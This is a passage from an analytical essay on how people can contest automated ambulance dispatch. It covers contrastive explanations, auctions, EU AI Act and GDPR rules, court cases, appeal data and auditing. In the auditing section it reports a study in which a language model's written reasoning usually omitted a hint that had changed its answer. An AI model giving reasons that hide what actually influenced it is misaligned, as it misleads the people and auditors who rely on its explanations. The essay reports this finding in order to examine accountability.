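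The method can shorten an explanation by listing the alternative's largest costs first and stopping once their total reaches the cost of the actual choice. For the exchange, B's 12-minute drive to call 2 is enough, since it exceeds the actual choice's 11 minutes.

Rachmut and colleagues prove that a valid explanation always exists if the solution is *k*-optimal (no change by *k* or fewer agents improves it) and the query involves at most *k* variables. If no valid explanation existed, the alternative in the query would be better than the solution, so changing *k* or fewer variables would improve the solution, which contradicts *k*-optimality. The 11-minute allocation is the best possible, so every query about it has a valid explanation.

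The same theorem also allows valid explanations that can reassure people about a worse decision. The 13-minute allocation, with A at call 1 and C at call 2, is 2-optimal. If caller 2 asks why A and C did not exchange calls, the institution can truthfully explain that the total would then be 5 + 10 = 15 minutes, even though an 11-minute allocation exists. Only a query about all three ambulances exposes the problem, because the alternative then takes 11 minutes and no valid explanation exists. A failure to find an explanation is therefore useful to an auditor.

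Rachmut and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on meeting-scheduling problems with ten agents, testing solutions that were only 1-optimal on 100 problems for each setting. The method always found a valid explanation when the query named random alternatives, but when the query named the best alternatives for the same variables, it found one in 86% of cases with three variables and 78% with seven. People who don't know which alternative to ask about, such as a caller who can't see the map, will rarely discover that the decision was poor.

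In a user study, 130 people read about a schedule for two meetings and compared a short justification for it with a longer one. Among those who compared a justification based on two people's preferences with one based on three, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand. When the longer one used four people's preferences, 81% preferred the shorter one. The study did not test whether either version helped people notice a bad schedule.

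The method takes the costs as given, so a query can change what the ambulances do but cannot change how much a minute counts or correct a wrong drive time. If every minute at call 1 should have counted three times as much, the agents would still justify sending B by comparing 13 with 11. If an incorrect location put B 2 minutes from call 2, they would cite the 2 minutes.

### Explanations of central plans and auctions

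*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, by Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, presents a method in which the user names only the feature they want, such as A going to call 1, and doesn't have to propose a complete alternative. The software adds that feature as a constraint and solves the problem again, with an objective that combines the quality of the new solution and the number of changes from the old one. It then lists the differences. Caller 1 would learn that if A came, C would have to drive 9 minutes to call 2, and the total would rise by 2.

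In a study of more than 240 people across four kinds of problem, participants were more satisfied with the original solution and less inclined to complain after reading these explanations. That is a good result if the solution deserves acceptance. Zehtabi and colleagues explained optimal solutions to problems that specified the objective. An equally clear explanation of an allocation based on a bad weight might discourage justified complaints.

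They contrast their approach with *counterfactual* explanations, which describe the inputs that would have produced the result the person wanted. Caller 1 might learn that A would have come if the call had been in the highest category. Someone whose call was in the wrong category would find this more useful than a total in minutes. But it would also teach callers which symptoms to report next time, and a service already struggling with exaggerated claims of urgency may not want to publish that.

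Bidders in an auction also can't easily check the result. In the VCG auction, the region owes A's owner 9, which equals C's bid for call 2. If the region claimed that C had bid 8, it could pay 8, and A's owner could not tell, because A's owner sees only A's own bids. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, studied auctions in which the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can cheat if no single bidder would notice. In their setting, the only sealed-bid auction that gives the auctioneer no reason to cheat is one in which the winner pays its own bid. That rule encourages bidders to misstate their costs. Publishing every bid would let the owners check the payments, but it could also help them collude.

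Caller 1 is not a bidder, so even a perfectly verifiable auction proves only to the ambulance companies that the region followed its rules.

### European law in December 2026

Point 5(d) of Annex III to the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems for evaluating emergency calls, dispatching emergency services, setting their priority, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly enough to include a tool that only listens to calls and helps the call-taker recognize life-threatening cases, but they exclude transcription, general disaster forecasts and training simulators.

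A system can count as high-risk even when a person makes the decision. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a wildfire system that recommends where to send staff and leaves the decision to people. Another system, which prepares information for positioning firefighters before a probable fire, is exempt as a preparatory tool. Human analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. The difference seems to be how directly the software's output determines where crews go. A mechanism that names an ambulance for each call looks much more like the first system.

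Crews are affected people too. Under the draft guidelines, allocating work by location generally falls outside the Act's high-risk entry on employment, but allocating it by punctuality, acceptance rates or performance ratings falls within it. An auction that gave less weight to a crew's bids because the crew had often arrived late could therefore trigger duties toward that crew.

It is less clear whether a simple auction counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list search and optimization methods among AI techniques, but exclude some systems that speed up established optimization methods, and programs that apply fixed, human-written rules of thumb. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that these exclusions contradict the Act's own explanation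 of what AI is. The 2026 amendment to the Act includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation" in a list of technologies for the bodies that check compliance, so some optimizers clearly qualify. An agent built on a language model would count. A sequential auction that awards each call to the lowest bid might not, though caller 1 would wait the same 6 minutes either way.

Deployers, meaning the organizations that use high-risk systems, will have several duties that match the parts of contestability:

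- They must tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting with decisions about them.
- They must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, who can override the system or stop it.
- They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a family that first hears about the allocation at an inquest.

None of these duties applies to dispatch yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems in Annex III to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), suppliers can keep selling an existing model without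 new obligations as long as its design stays the same. A public ambulance service could therefore run an unchanged allocation system until 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output in a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right covers decisions with a human in the loop, and gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. The amendment did not move that date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a caller who demanded an explanation today might well be told that no dispatch system is legally high-risk yet.

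Under Article 86, an affected person would receive a reason for the decision but would not be entitled to a different one. The AI Act also lets people complain to a national authority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several countries had not yet appointed all of these authorities in mid-2026. The Commission's final guidelines on high-risk systems are due by August 2027.

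Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest it. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and health data gets extra protection. An unconscious patient can't consent, so a service that dispatched ambulances automatically would probably need such a law.

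A dispatcher's approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a dispatch decision might still count as automated if dispatchers approve nearly every recommendation within seconds. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The flip point for caller 1 is similar, but it concerns the weight on a category of call, which is a policy and not anyone's personal data.

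The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi then reported that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Governments were still revising the wider package in May (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The consultancy usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Until then, the existing Article 22 applies.

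The EU's AI Act does not cover England's ambulance services. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of the GDPR's Article 22 with looser rules. These rules still let people contest significant automated decisions, and they keep tighter limits on the use of health data.

### What courts will examine

Lawsuits provide most of the remedies after an emergency, and courts examine mistakes more readily than priorities.

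In the English case *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack, and she suffered serious brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the London Ambulance Service liable, because it had accepted the call and had no good reason for the delay. Lord Woolf noted that an ambulance had been available and there was no conflict of priorities. He suggested that the service might not be liable if the complaint was about how it allocated its resources, as Caller 1's is.

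Contesting an outcome is harder under American law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that constitutional due process generally doesn't require the government to protect people from private harm. A person with no right to an ambulance therefore has no constitutional right to a hearing about which ambulance was sent. State law varies, but many courts hold that an emergency service owes its duty to the public as a whole rather than to individuals. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), the victims of a break-in could not sue, even though a dispatcher had given the call a lower priority than police rules required and officers had left without finding the attackers.

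Plaintiffs have a stronger case when someone has made them a promise. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a 911 operator told a woman that help would come "right away" but recorded the wrong address, and she died. New York's highest court upheld damages because she had relied on the assurance. An automatic message that an ambulance is on its way might create the same kind of duty, and a mechanism that then reassigned the ambulance might breach it.

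American courts have examined algorithms when the government was taking away something people already had. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let Houston's teachers pursue a due process claim over performance scores from a private company's secret software, because the teachers had no way to check whether the scores were right. The teachers had a legally protected interest in their jobs, but a caller waiting for an ambulance usually has no such interest in getting one.

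An injured person could also sue the software's maker. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so the person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. They will still have to show that the software was defective, which should be possible if it lost track of B but much harder if it minimized total minutes exactly as the ambulance service had asked.

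A judge is therefore less likely to review the service's choice of weight than any other part of the decision, even though that choice is the most likely to matter to caller 1.

### How often people object, and how often they win

There seem to be no good figures on how often people contest ambulance allocations, or on whether they succeed more often when software made the decision than when a dispatcher did. Other fields offer some evidence, mostly about people who had weeks to contest a decision.

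American health insurance has some of the clearest data on appeals. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44% of the decisions they appealed. A companion KFF analysis of private Medicare plans found that 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance were appealed, and nearly 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate would probably be lower if everyone did. But a rate that high suggests that many people who accepted a refusal would have won. Insurers use both staff and software for these decisions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of automation.

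Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused claimants of fraud, often with no human review. The state later re-examined 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% involved no fraud. Many people had missed the deadline to appeal because the agency sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Caller 1 is even less likely to object, since an ambulance did arrive and there was no sign that a closer one existed.

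Collective objections to a rule can succeed where individual appeals would not. In August 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set grades for exams cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Schools could appeal on limited grounds, such as wrong data, but the main grievance was that the model relied on a school's past results. Students protested, and the government abandoned the grades within four days. As with caller 1, the calculation had worked as intended, and the students objected to what it counted. They won because hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning and could compare them. Emergency callers call at different times of the year and never meet, so someone else would have to compare their cases.

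### Auditing the mechanism and answering for it

Supporters of mechanisms argue that such comparisons are easier with software. An ordinary auction or optimizer gives the same result every time it runs on the same data, so an auditor can replay a year of calls. The auditor could list every case with a flip point below 3, or check whether one district always waits for the second-closest ambulance. Control rooms keep recordings and notes, but an auditor can't replay dispatchers' judgments. A dispatcher who sent B instead of A may not remember why a month later, and may sincerely give a reason that played no part at the time.

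This advantage depends on what the system records. If the log wrongly shows B 2 minutes from call 2, rerunning the process from that log will reproduce the wrong decision, and an auditor will need the crew's account to find the error. The public also needs access. An expert could in principle have repeated the calculation behind the Houston teachers' scores, but the company kept the method secret.

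Language-model agents weaken the case considerably. They may answer differently when asked the same thing twice, and the reasons they give can leave out what influenced them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment that added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a service still shouldn't give caller 1 a model's explanation of its choice as the reason unless it can test that explanation against the logged inputs. If an ordinary program makes the award, the service can at least replay that step.

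Critics argue that even a fully auditable mechanism may leave nobody answerable. The region's board can blame the contractor who coded the weights, the contractor can say that it followed the specification, and the dispatcher can say that the recommendation looked normal. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which is that blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the automated system did. Under the veto design described earlier, blame could fall this way on a dispatcher who had time to check only one of five allocations but was on record as having had the chance to cancel all five.

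Human command doesn't reliably make outcomes easier to contest, as the Grand Canyon review showed. A dispatcher can explain a single decision but probably didn't choose the national targets behind it.

The audit argument and the answerability argument concern different powers, so a service can act on both. It can use its logs to show what the software computed, and it can require a named official to approve each change to the weights and publish it with the date, the reasons and some worked cases. One case could show that when two calls have equal weight, a patient will sometimes get the second-closest ambulance. Patients' groups could then object before the change takes effect. This works less well when five agencies share a mechanism, because each can say that the others insisted on the weights. Their agreement would have to name one person or body that can change them.
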